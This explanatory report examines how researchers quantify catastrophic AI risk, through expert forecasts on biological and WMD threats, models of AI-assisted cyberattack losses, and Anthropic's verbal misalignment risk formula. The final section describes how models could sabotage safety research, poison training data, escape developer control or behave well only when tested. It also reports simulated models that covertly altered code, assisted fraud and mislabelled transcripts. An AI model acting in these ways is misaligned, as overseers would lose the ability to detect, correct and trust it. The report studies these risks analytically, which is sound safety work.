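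PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* reports that one panellist made a similar objection to the question on jobs. If AI put 200 graphic designers who earned $50,000 each out of work for a year, the losses would exceed $1 million, the threshold for "substantial" harm, even if everyone else benefited. By the same arithmetic, putting two million such workers out of work would count as a catastrophe.

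Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other problems with the scale. The lasting loss of democracy might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, yet both count as catastrophic. The scale also has a gap, so a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" but too small for "catastrophic". The researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

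The Delphi study also reported means, while FRI reported medians. If a few experts gave very high probabilities, this alone could create a large gap between the two studies' figures.

The choice of panel may have raised the Delphi figures further. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Each expert also rated only the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that worry them most. Because the studies differ in all these ways, nobody can say how much each difference affects the figures.

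Whether a forecast is correct can also depend on how the question is worded. FRI's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count under the survey's rules because Anthropic had already released both models.

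### The disagreement that remains

Forecasters still disagree when they answer the same question. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments about threats to humanity. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares their forecasts for engineered pathogens. The median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe, and the median biorisk expert gave 3%, about four times as high. For human extinction, the medians were 0.01% and 1%, a 100-fold difference.

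The two groups therefore disagree most about the most extreme outcomes. The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about the much smaller disaster in the 2026 survey.

Another FRI project brought together 22 experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about AI. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Different definitions can't explain this gap of more than 160 times, because the two groups worked on the same question together.

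The 2026 panel's written reasons partly explain why its members disagreed. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress would leave society less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident of this, and no past case shows which group is right.

### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

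In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median respondent expected AI to match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test after 2030. Williams and colleagues then ran a comparison with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The median forecast was too late by at least five years, for an ability that the respondents themselves considered dangerous.

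The risk is probably not 1.5% a year now, even though the condition attached to that forecast has come true. Respondents who thought the milestone was years away probably imagined an AI that was also far better than o3 at everything else. A later FRI survey supports this reading. A different panel made its forecasts after o3 had passed the test, and the median for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%.

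Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

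The forecasters were too optimistic about other technologies. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Their failure to expect change was therefore specific to AI.

### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

The later survey also tested whether people could predict how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Before the results of the Active Site trial came out, 77 people predicted what share of the novices in each group would complete the three core laboratory tasks (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

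| Forecasters (median) | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The superforecasters were the most accurate group and the virologists were the least accurate, although the virologists knew the most about the work. Perhaps experts forget how hard a technique is for a beginner. The ranking is uncertain because none of the differences between groups was statistically significant, but the same order appeared in more than three-quarters of the simulated samples that Parry and colleagues drew from their data.

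All three groups of forecasters expected AI to help. They were more clearly wrong about the AI group's success rate than about the effect of AI. The median forecast implied that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.3. That is inside the trial's wide confidence interval, so a larger trial might have shown that the forecasters were partly right.

The respondents underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written virology test, and then overestimated how much AI would help people do practical work. An analyst can't fix both errors by shifting every forecast in the same direction.

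Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasts had varied widely at first, with the middle half ranging from 0.005% to 1%, but they moved considerably closer together. Some of this agreement may be conformity, because the forecasters had also seen one another's answers.

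They also said how the results of a future trial would change their estimates. If 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% without it, their median for the outbreak would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the earlier survey's experts gave for AI that lets half of non-experts make influenza. The two panels seem to agree on how much laboratory skill matters, but their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

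### The Lugar survey

Forecasts of attacks with weapons of mass destruction predate modern AI, and some are old enough to compare with what happened. The best-known set is in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 security experts and received 85 replies.

| Attack | Within 5 years: median (mean) | Within 10 years: median (mean) |
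|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) |
| Radiological ("dirty") bomb affecting much of a city | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) |

Lugar wrote that the combined risk of an attack was "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70% over ten. None of the attacks in the questions had happened by the time *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reviewed the survey. The question on chemical weapons covered only attacks by terrorists, so attacks by governments, such as those in the Syrian civil war, don't count.

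Booker and colleagues could not work out how Lugar had arrived at 50% and 70%. He may have treated the four medians as independent risks, which gives 48% over five years and 67% over ten. But Lugar wrote that the risks were not independent, and if an attack of one kind makes the others more likely, the combined figure would be lower. This may be why he wrote "as high as", though many later readers ignored such qualifications.

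Five years without an attack would not be enough to invalidate the experts' five-year estimates. An event with a 25% chance fails to happen three times out of four, and even a combined forecast of 50% would be compatible with no attack in that time. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on arms control, was too strict when it suggested, after four years without an attack, that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the estimates to be valid. But if the risk had been 50% in every five-year period, the chance of fifteen years without an attack would have been only one in eight. The record therefore suggests that the forecasts were too high, but does not show by how much. When Booker and colleagues used this record to update the five-year nuclear forecast, as an illustration, the mean fell only from 16.4% to 12.8%.

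The answers give further reason for doubt. The median estimate for a chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years, although a constant risk of 15% every five years would reach about 28% over ten. Booker and colleagues also found that about 12% of answers on attacks were between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in the ranges on either side. Many people probably answered exactly 50%, which can mean "I don't know".

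The choice of experts could also have raised the figures. Critics quoted by Booker and colleagues point out that people who worry about security threats are more likely to become security experts, and that a greater threat makes their expertise more valuable. Lugar wanted to draw attention to the danger and said the survey was not meant to be a scientific poll. Yet of 119 later documents that cited it, 105 used or mentioned it without seriously criticising its methods, and only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied.

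In December 2008, a commission mandated by the US Congress also predicted that terrorists were likely to attack with biological or nuclear weapons within five years, according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. No major attack of this kind followed.

The newer studies avoid some of the Lugar survey's faults. Booker and colleagues recommend pilot tests, clear definitions, ranges instead of single figures, and a record of each expert's reasoning. The Delphi study included a pilot test, let experts spread their answers across several outcomes, and collected their reasons. These methods make it easier to see why experts disagree, but nobody has shown that they make forecasts of catastrophes more accurate.

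### From short questions to rare catastrophes

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. If the accurate forecasters had held similar views about catastrophes, everyone else would have had a reason to adopt those views.

The Active Site survey points slightly in the other direction. Before the results, the 15 people who predicted the trial best had a median outbreak forecast of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. Individual forecasts varied widely in both groups, so this small difference is only weak evidence.

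Predicting little change may also work well on short-term questions, but it is no use for forecasting catastrophes. Someone who always does it will be right about a rare catastrophe in almost every year, and badly wrong in the year when it happens. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Superforecasters expected less from AI than experts did, both on the benchmarks and in the Active Site trial, which made them less accurate on the benchmarks and more accurate on the trial. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

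Forecasters also can't learn much from rare events because, as Righetti noted, such events give few chances to check a forecast. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. Ten years without an epidemic would have a 99% chance if the first were right and a 90% chance if the second were. That outcome would only slightly favour the first forecaster, although their estimates of expected harm differ by a factor of ten. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can check hundreds of predictions in a single year.

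On questions whose answers are now known, the median of the tournament's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, because errors in different directions partly cancelled out. Taking the median can't remove an error that most of the panel shares, such as the belief that AI would not match virologists until after 2030. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but most of its forecasts of the risk of existential catastrophe by that year were so low that nearly all of them would be consistent with no catastrophe occurring.

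## Numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Unlike deliberate epidemics, cyberattacks happen every day, and police forces, insurers and security companies record part of what they cost. Researchers can therefore base their estimates on real attacks and losses, and later check those estimates against new records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested its method on cyberattack first, partly for this reason and partly because AI was already increasing the risk.

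The records still have large gaps. Criminals seldom publicise their failures, victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and some attacks go unnoticed. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found very little public data on how often each stage of an attack succeeds. The figures also change quickly. In one survey they used, the average ransom paid fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025.

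### Estimates of total losses

Anterola and colleagues base their model on worldwide cybercrime losses of about $500 billion a year, not on the $16.6 billion that people reported to the FBI for 2024. Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti produced the larger figure in early 2026, after reviewing 27 earlier estimates. They extrapolated to the whole world from one survey of British businesses and one of American individuals, and also used worldwide spending on cybersecurity. Their total includes the cost of responding to attacks but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, which are harder to measure.

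Even the bottom of their range, $100 billion to $1 trillion, is six times the FBI's figure. This tenfold range is too wide to detect AI's effect from the totals alone. If AI added $50 billion a year, the new total would still be well inside the range. Righetti's interval for yearly deaths from lone biological attackers is far wider, spanning a factor of about 240.

### The six steps of the SaferAI method

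In December 2025 researchers led by SaferAI published risk models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model goes from a scenario to an expected yearly loss in six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each one combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The categories allowed 560 combinations, and the researchers cut these to nine by looking at past attacks, plausibility and how much AI was likely to help. The nine range from fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
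2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The probability of success is itself a product of up to 14 stages, taken from a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour called MITRE ATT&CK.
3. Estimate the baseline value of each factor, without useful help from AI. The sources are police and industry statistics, press reports and past cases, and a cybersecurity expert reviews every figure.
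4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. The researchers used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 tasks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve the benchmark tasks up to a given level of difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, the random sampling that Righetti also used, to get a range of possible yearly losses.

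To test the review in step 3, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This is a good sign, although the test involved only one person.

Step 4 is weaker because neither benchmark tests whether an AI system can deceive people, which is central to several of the scenarios. One of these is phishing (fraudulent messages) by amateurs, which had the largest estimated increase in risk of the nine from the AI systems of late 2025, although that estimate depends on tests that have little to do with phishing.

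### One scenario in numbers

The scenario that Murray and colleagues worked out most fully is ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The attackers are groups of about ten people, and the victims are companies with 75 to 250 employees. The baseline estimates are:

| Factor | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
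| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | – |
| Ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Ten groups that each make 200 attempts a year and succeed 6.4% of the time carry out 128 successful attacks a year. At roughly $0.8 million each, these attacks cause about $102 million in damage a year. The ransom figure is an average that includes victims who refuse to pay. About 30% of victims pay, at about $550,000 each.

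The estimate of the number of groups combines data and guesswork. The researchers estimated from industry reports that about 700 groups carry out ransomware attacks. They then narrowed this in stages to groups of the right size that attack the right companies in the right way. They took some of the fractions from surveys and assumed others, such as the one-third of groups that have about ten members.

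They then checked whether the result was realistic. Each group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, which is a plausible income for ten criminals. If all such criminals earned at the same rate, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million, and the company Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. This check covers only the ransoms, which are a fifth of the damage in this scenario. The recovery costs may be too high because they come from a survey that asked companies about their most significant attack.

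The $102 million figure also comes from multiplying best estimates. The ranges for groups, attempts and damage all extend further above the best estimate than below it, so the average yearly loss implied by the model is probably higher.

The published estimates with AI come from simulated experts:

| AI available to the attackers | Most likely yearly loss | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| The best of late 2025 | $103 million | $9 million to $1.7 billion |
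| Able to solve the hardest tasks used from both benchmarks | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The $103 million in the first row is not comparable to the $102 million baseline, because it is the peak of a simulated distribution with a long upper tail, and the baseline did not come from a simulation. When the researchers compared averages, they found that the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one.

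### Human and simulated experts

Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine scenarios, small-company ransomware. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then give them again after a group discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

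Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario, so the researchers could compare their estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together, and the human panel's increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated panel's. Murray and colleagues therefore warn that the simulated results may be too low throughout. They published the human panel's totals only as charts.

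The human answers had problems too. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline they were supposed to adjust, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. The experts disagreed most about quantities, including the number of attackers. Righetti had similar trouble estimating the number of people who would attempt a biological attack.

The simulated experts sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI system, which is illogical because they were instructed to assume that it could do everything the weaker one could. In two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, they estimated that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the expected loss, partly because unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But the reduction is at least partly a by-product of the method, because their ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which removed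 the highest losses and lowered the average.

### Independence and extreme losses

The probability of success at each stage is conditional on success at the one before. This avoids the crudest mistake, treating the stages as independent. However, the models allow only success or failure at each stage. In a real attack, an intruder may get through an early stage clumsily and leave traces that make a later stage harder. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out such connections.

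In the models, the four main factors also depend on AI's abilities but not directly on one another. If AI made attacks more profitable, more criminals would probably take them up, and companies that lost money would probably improve their defences. The models include neither reaction. They hold defences constant and assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, with no working safeguards.

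The other main caveat is that the experts' ranges for the average damage from an attack may not fully account for extreme losses. Rare, enormous attacks may account for much of the expected loss, but people are bad at allowing for them when they estimate an average. The researchers think it would be better to model the extremes separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses will exceed a given amount. Kaplan and Garrick recommended presenting risk as a curve of these probabilities.

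This is a serious gap in an estimate of catastrophic risk. The $2.9 billion at the top of the ransomware table adds up many attacks on small companies, so it doesn't show how likely a single disaster is. The models also cover only attacks that people start, so they leave out cases where an AI agent attacked outside systems unprompted. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

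### The calculation by Anterola and colleagues

Anterola and colleagues built on the SaferAI method in July 2026, but tried to cover all cybercrime. For each type of attack they calculate

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. They define AI's contribution as the difference from the baseline, added up over all types of attack.

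For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, their figures without AI are 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million in damage per success, or $100 billion in damage a year. They then suppose that anyone can use an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. This adds 5,000 attempts (10%), of which 60% succeed. The additional harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The same procedure for ten types of attack gives a total additional harm of $67.9 billion.

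The worked figures include only the additional attempts, so they are narrower than the definition. Existing criminals would presumably use the model too, but the calculation leaves their success rate unchanged. Including their use of the model would increase the total.

Very few of the inputs are data:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide losses without AI | $500 billion a year | Outside estimate from surveys and spending |
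| Mythos Preview's record on a simulated company network | 6 successes in 10 attempts | Test result |
| Success of additional attacks on real large companies | 60% | Assumption that real attacks go as well as the test |
| Success of additional attacks of other types | 0.1% to 30% | Authors' assumption |
| Division of losses among ten types of attack | For example, 50,000 attempts at 50% and $4 million | Authors' assumption, fitted to add up to $500 billion |
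| Additional attempts because of AI | 2% to 20% | Authors' assumption |
| Effect of AI on defence | None | Authors' assumption |

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and call their values illustrative. They also point out that multiplying the probabilities of the separate stages of an attack on a large company gives a success rate of 8.4%, which contradicts the 60% from the test. They use the higher figure without explaining the difference.

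The test result has little influence on the $67.9 billion total. It affects only the two types of attack on large companies, which contribute $18 billion. The other $49.9 billion comes from less skilled crime, such as phishing and common malware, which the test does not measure. The calculation would still give that $49.9 billion if the AI model had failed all ten attempts.

The baseline figures are also hard to reconcile with SaferAI's. Anterola and colleagues put ransomware against small companies at $55 billion a year, more than 500 times SaferAI's $102 million. SaferAI's scenario covers only a narrow part of this crime, which explains some of the gap. But the July paper attributes $155 billion a year to ransomware and similar attacks on companies of all sizes, about 190 times the $813 million that Chainalysis recorded in ransoms. In SaferAI's example, recovery costs only about four times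 as much as the ransom, so the $155 billion looks too high unless most of the damage goes unrecorded.

The paper varies two of its assumptions. If worldwide losses are $100 billion or $1 trillion, AI's contribution becomes $13.6 billion or $135.8 billion. If defenders' use of AI prevented three-quarters of the additional harm from less skilled crime, the central figure would fall to $30.7 billion. The paper's only firm conclusion is that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion a year to losses. This seems reasonable, because the central figure would have to be 68 times too high for the conclusion to be wrong. However, the $1 billion threshold comes from California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which applies to a single incident, and the paper acknowledges that a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes does not meet it.

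### Adjusting for how openly a model is released

Anterola and colleagues multiply the additional harm by a number that represents how easily attackers can get hold of the model. Public access counts as 1:

| Type of release | Multiplier | Additional harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published, so that anyone can copy and alter the model | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer | 1 | $67.9 billion |
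| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| Approved customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's staff only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

Some multipliers vary by attacker. For an AI model restricted to approved customers, the multiplier is 0.001 for the least skilled criminals and 0.09 for states, whose agents could more easily pose as legitimate customers.

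None of these multipliers was measured, so the table shows only how well restricting a model to approved customers would have to work, not that the restriction is safe. To bring the additional harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with a public release. Anterola and colleagues treat this as a target for auditors, who would need to know how often identity checks fail, how often attackers get around monitoring, and how well the developer protects the model from theft.

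### Why biology gets no number

The paper proposes a threshold for cyberattack that doesn't depend on any of these dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completed a standard simulated attack from start to finish, within a fixed number of attempts and a fixed computing budget. The paper states the rule in terms of a confidence bound above zero, but a single success meets it.

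The model for biological weapons uses the same formula, but assigns no values to the number of attacks or the harm from each one, and includes no numerical threshold. Cybercrime has at least partial records for all three terms of the formula, so researchers can correct a bad estimate. The biological weapons model treats the frequency of sophisticated biological attacks in modern times as effectively zero, which leaves nothing to check experts' estimates against.

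Biology also lacks a test that could serve the same purpose as the simulated network. Anterola and colleagues wanted one that current models have not mastered, that several organisations have validated, and that covers the whole route from idea to attack. The Virology Capabilities Test meets the first two requirements but covers only part of the route. Anthropic's planning trials cover more of it, but outsiders can't repeat them. The main missing evidence is a set of expert estimates of how much AI helps at the practical stages, which may remain hard even if a model supplies all the information.

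Righetti did put numbers on a biological attack, using judgement where he had no data. The two positions are compatible, because a rough estimate can help a company or government decide what to worry about even if it can't be proved, whereas a threshold that regulators might one day enforce needs evidence that outsiders can check.

### How quickly the capability inputs date

The simulated network in the July calculation is The Last Ones, built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Two months later, Mythos Preview finished in six out of ten attempts.

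The AI Security Institute then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

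The first success on the weakly defended network came less than eight months before the results on the hardest one. The inputs to both sets of risk models became outdated just as quickly. SaferAI took a score of 55% on Cybench as the best performance of late 2025, and treated an AI system that could solve Cybench's hardest tasks as hypothetical. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as too easy. Their reference AI model, Mythos Preview, was out of date by December.

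Scores also depend on how much computing power the testers allow. On The Last Ones, performance improved by up to 59% when researchers allowed ten times as much computing power, with no sign of levelling off. Modellers should therefore report the computing budget as well as the date for any capability input.

None of these results is a real-world success rate. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on Zero Energy. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, a setup error gave it a head start, and no security team was watching. The quickest run took more than five hours, and in that time staff at a real company might notice the intrusion and disconnect the affected machines. An analyst who treated this result as Anterola and colleagues treated the earlier one would have to assume that every attack on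 a real company succeeds.

Such attacks could still do harm with a lower success rate in the real world. Thesis9 puts the computing cost of the quickest run at about $50, and the criminals in SaferAI's scenario make a good living with a success rate of 6.4%. If attempts become this cheap, AI may increase the number of attacks by far more than the 2% to 20% that Anterola and colleagues assumed. They acknowledge that the number of attacks could come to depend on AI's capabilities instead of the number of criminals. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

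## Estimating harm from AI agents acting on their own

The cyberattack models all start with a person who decides to attack. When an AI agent does damage that no user asked for, there are no attackers to count, and no catastrophe of this kind has happened yet. The most detailed public estimate of this risk, in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, is therefore a formula that uses words instead of numbers.

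### Why there are no past events to count

Agents do cause smaller incidents, but public records of them aren't enough to calculate a rate. The AI Incident Database relies on reports that people choose to submit. MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, which uses a language model to grade the harm in each incident, warns that the reports vary in quality and that voluntary reporting biases the sample. The database also omits the far larger number of tasks that agents finish without trouble, which is needed to calculate a rate.

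Better reporting would not solve the problem, because people cannot report sabotage they don't detect. If a model secretly weakened its developer's safety research, people might never trace the result to the model, and the record would then be as empty as if no model had ever tried.

Developers use indirect evidence, such as capability tests that measure whether a model could do serious harm and conceal it. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, covers the model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively.

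Alignment assessments examine what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran leading models as agents in simulated high-stakes settings. They describe models covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud, and mislabelling transcripts to influence later decisions.

Developers also draw on experience with earlier models, since they train each model in much the same way as the last and have often observed the last one in use for months. Finally, they combine all this evidence in a structured argument. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) stated, for each possible route to catastrophe, how much reassurance came from the model's capabilities, its goals and tendencies, the company's ability to detect and respond, and other factors. The evidence was strongly reassuring about harms that would require the model to work reliably for a long time without being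 detected, but less so about harms from one-off actions.

### Anthropic's formula

The misalignment section of the August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that only Anthropic's staff use, as of 15 July 2026.

Anthropic defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it can influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable, or contrary to the model's constitution. The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This definition includes scheming, even when the output looks harmless, and excludes honest mistakes.

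Total risk is the expected catastrophic harm from all such computations that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic first divides it into three parts:

total risk = natural misalignment on eight listed pathways + natural misalignment on other pathways + engineered misalignment

Natural misalignment emerges without anyone intending it. Engineered misalignment is the result of a deliberate act, such as corrupting the training data. The eight pathways are:

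1. Holding back effort on safety research in general.
2. Undermining particular pieces of safety research.
3. Planting flaws in code that would help future misaligned models.
4. Corrupting the training data of future models.
5. Escaping the company's control and operating independently.
6. Running inside the company without authorisation.
7. Undermining research at other large AI developers.
8. Undermining decisions in major governments.

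The company then divides the risk from these eight pathways by type of misalignment:

risk on the listed pathways = known + unknown severe pervasive + unknown severe context-dependent

Misalignment counts as known if there is reason to think it probably exists, and as severe if it could contribute to one of the pathways. Pervasive misalignment appears over a broad range of inputs, so researchers would expect to see it in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough that they could miss it.

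Finally, Anthropic factors the risk from each type:

risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm given occurrence × share of harm left unmitigated

As a hypothetical example, if a type of misalignment had a 10% chance of existing and would cause $1 billion of damage without safeguards, and safeguards would prevent 90% of that damage, its expected harm would be $10 million.

### How words fill the terms

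Anthropic does not put numbers into the formula. It supports verbal ratings with a series of claims:

| Type of misalignment | Probability of occurrence | Expected harm given occurrence | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm (Claim 4) | Low, combined with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

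Claims 7 and 8 cover the remaining two parts of the total. Claim 7 is that the list of pathways is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low.

The unrated term matters because pervasive misalignment in a capable model could do enormous harm, and Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent this. The low result therefore depends on how improbable "very unlikely" is. One reader might take the phrase to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000, and their estimates of expected harm would differ by a factor of 500.

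Anthropic concludes that this kind of misalignment is "very unlikely" by combining four weaker arguments. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each lead it to "unlikely" on their own. Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, and the training methods Anthropic actually used, each lead it to "somewhat unlikely". Together, four arguments can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason, and most of these depend on researchers recognising misalignment when they look for it.

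The support for the other ratings is also informal. For known misalignment, Anthropic argues that the models it has seen misbehave were trying to do well at their assigned task. For context-dependent misalignment, it argues in part that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough.

### The claim that carries most weight

Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, Mowshowitz summarises the evidence that the models were poor, in tests, at reasoning that doesn't appear in their written thoughts, leaving things out of those thoughts, and disguising their actions.

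Most of the terms in the formula depend on Claim 1, which is not itself a term. If models were good at hiding signs of serious misalignment, Anthropic could not infer from a lack of signs that it is improbable. Anthropic also needs to have seen the worst instances of known misalignment to judge it fairly harmless.

The argument about safeguards also depends on Claim 1. Anthropic reasons that, for most harms that could arise inside the company, a misaligned model would make several attempts, many would happen where the company is monitoring, monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then deal with the problem. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, given the steps before it, all four would hold about two-thirds of the time. A model with strong covert capabilities could cause several steps to fail at once. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other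 claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

### Objections to the estimate

Mowshowitz accepts that the formula is correct but questions its usefulness, because it is true by definition and nobody knows how to measure its terms. Murray and colleagues also multiply several factors in their ransomware model, but they could check part of the result against records, while Anthropic has no such check.

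The formula is still useful because it shows which judgements the rating depends on. A critic can reject one claim and see how that affects the rating, as Mowshowitz does. Readers can also see that Anthropic left one of the terms blank, which they could not tell from a rating of "low" alone.

The evidence for the terms is a bigger problem, since most of it is an absence of bad signs. How much an absence proves depends on how good the search was. If a well-behaved model never shows signs of misalignment, then after a search that finds nothing,

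odds of misalignment = odds before the search × chance that the search would miss it

If a search would catch nine out of ten misaligned models, finding nothing cuts the odds that a model is misaligned by 90%. If it would catch only one in ten, finding nothing cuts those odds by just 10%.

Nobody knows where Anthropic's methods fall between these two cases. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave better when they do. Mowshowitz argues that a dangerously misaligned model would be especially likely to do this, so the tests would be weakest in the case that matters most. He also worries that developers who know what they will measure may end up training models to do well on the measurement. Anthropic had Claude review the assessment, and that review, published in the report, raised the same concern.

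Context-dependent misalignment could make this a serious problem. A model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Researchers would then see nothing wrong in any test they ran, however often the model misbehaved in real work. Anthropic says it is less confident about this type of misalignment than about pervasive misalignment.

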